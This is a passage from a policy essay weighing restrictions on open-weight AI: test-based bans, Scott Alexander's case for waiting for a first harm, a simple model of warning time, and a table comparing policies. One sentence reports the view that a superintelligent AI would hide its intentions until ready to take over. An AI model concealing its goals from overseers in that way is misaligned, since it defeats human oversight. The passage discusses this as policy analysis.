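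Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* argues that the innovation and liberty lost to such restrictions would outweigh the harm open models do now. This view is reasonable for current models, but applying it to an AGI would require new evidence. The signatories of the industry letter hosted by Microsoft add that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure.

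A narrower ban would apply only to models that fail a test, which comes close to giving the red zone legal force. The mandatory tests that Dario Amodei proposed in Anthropic's July post could lead to such a ban. But Zhang finds that although British and American agencies recognise restrictions on open release as one of the strongest safeguards available, no clear mechanism exists for using them.

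Neither kind of ban works well if only one country adopts it, because developers elsewhere can still publish. Khawam argues that export controls can still help after publication, but only if they target the right chokepoints. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global and that China would have to take part. He thinks limited cooperation against biological weapons may be possible because it serves China's interests too. An agreement limited to biological weapons would be easier to reach than a general ban, and it might cover the abilities for which open release is hardest to defend.

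### Waiting for a first harm

The blogger Scott Alexander expects a ban once open AI causes harm, and would leave open models alone until then. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, he predicts that open weights probably won't last, but he doesn't want AI safety campaigners to spend their influence on banning them. His argument is partly political. He writes that people resist even small sacrifices to prevent a disaster, then demand drastic action after the first sign of one. He therefore thinks campaigners should push for early action only where waiting for that sign would be too late.

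He thinks a takeover by superintelligent AI meets this condition, because such a system would hide its intentions until it was ready. He thinks hacking with open models does not, because although criminals might cause billions of dollars in damage, governments would act long before the internet collapsed. Biological terrorism worries him more, but he notes that the median past attack by a non-state group on Wikipedia's list killed no one. AI will make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, and he expects even an attack that killed two people to lead to a ban.

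Alexander identifies the main weakness himself. Biological attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that nobody may attempt one between the doubling and the thousandfold increase, in which case there would be no warning. He replies that AI would probably make attempts more frequent as well as more deadly, and that hacking alone would get the public's attention.

A simple model shows how much depends on speed. If attempts come at random at an average rate of λ a year, the chance of seeing none in T years is:

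P(no warning) = e^(−λT)

Going from a twofold to a thousandfold increase takes about nine doublings, or three years if effectiveness doubles every four months. With one attempt every two years on average, the chance of no warning in that time would be about 22 per cent. If the same increase took only one year, the chance would be about 61 per cent. These rates are invented, but they suggest that the counterargument is serious even for fairly rapid progress. Both figures would be lower if attempts became more frequent, as Alexander expects.

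Open release could shorten the warning period further, because the AI capability available to everyone grows in jumps, staying at the level of the best open model until someone publishes a better one. If that next model is an AGI, the first attack and the worst one could both come after a release that no government can reverse. A warning is useful only if it comes from a weaker open model or a closed system.

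His argument also relies on closed developers staying about six months ahead, which would give them time to warn of dangers and prepare. That assumption is plausible for professional-level AGI but fits research-level AGI less well. Alexander recalls that he opposed OpenAI's original plan to be open because he expected that anyone with the model could become their own frontier laboratory. He is less worried now because people can use an open model without being able to improve on it. A published system that did AI research by itself would revive his original worry, at least about people with enough chips.

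Under this policy, governments would decide after real harm had occurred, which would give them better evidence than any test. But the harm might come from a foreign model, which a domestic ban would leave in circulation. Governments could improve the plan with little effort by agreeing now on what counts as a warning, who would investigate whether an open model contributed to the harm, and which releases would stop during the investigation.

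### Policies for each case

| Policy | If release comes soon | If it comes late | If it never comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zones and red lines | Developers can use them now, but judge themselves | Limits can change as defences improve | They can still guide closed services |
| Tiers set by public bodies | Standards may not be ready | Countries have time to agree on tests | The same tests can cover closed systems |
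| Staged release | Defenders get a head start | Each model provides evidence for the next | Approved users keep some access |
| Antitrust exchange | It may speed up release | Users get more choice of supplier | Weaker open models limit the owners' power |
| Blanket ban | It works only if all leading countries join in time | It costs years of benefit from harmless models | It may cause this outcome and entrench the owners |
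| Waiting for a first harm | The warning may come too late | Weaker models may give a useful warning | It does nothing about who controls AGI |
| Stronger defences | They limit the damage | They make a later release safer | They protect against closed and stolen systems |
| Independent inspection of closed developers | Governments learn what is coming | Inspectors develop better tests | It is a main check on the owners |

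Stronger defences help in every column, and any country can start building them without waiting for others. Özcan and colleagues recommend national teams that track AI-enabled attacks, regular exercises that combine cyber and biological threats, and closer supervision of laboratory equipment and materials. Checks on synthetic DNA orders would work the same way whether the customer had used an open model, a closed one or a textbook.

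Independent testing also helps in all three cases if inspectors can examine a closed system before its owner decides what to do with it. The inspectors could warn defenders about an AGI that competitors may soon match, or check how the owner uses it if no competitor ever matches it. In the third case, they would need continuing access, since an owner can change a closed system after it passes a test.

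Better security for unpublished weights is the other measure that fits every case. It stops thieves from cutting short the time a staged release needs or ending a policy of permanent secrecy. It also strengthens the owner's exclusive control, so governments should pair it with inspection from the start.
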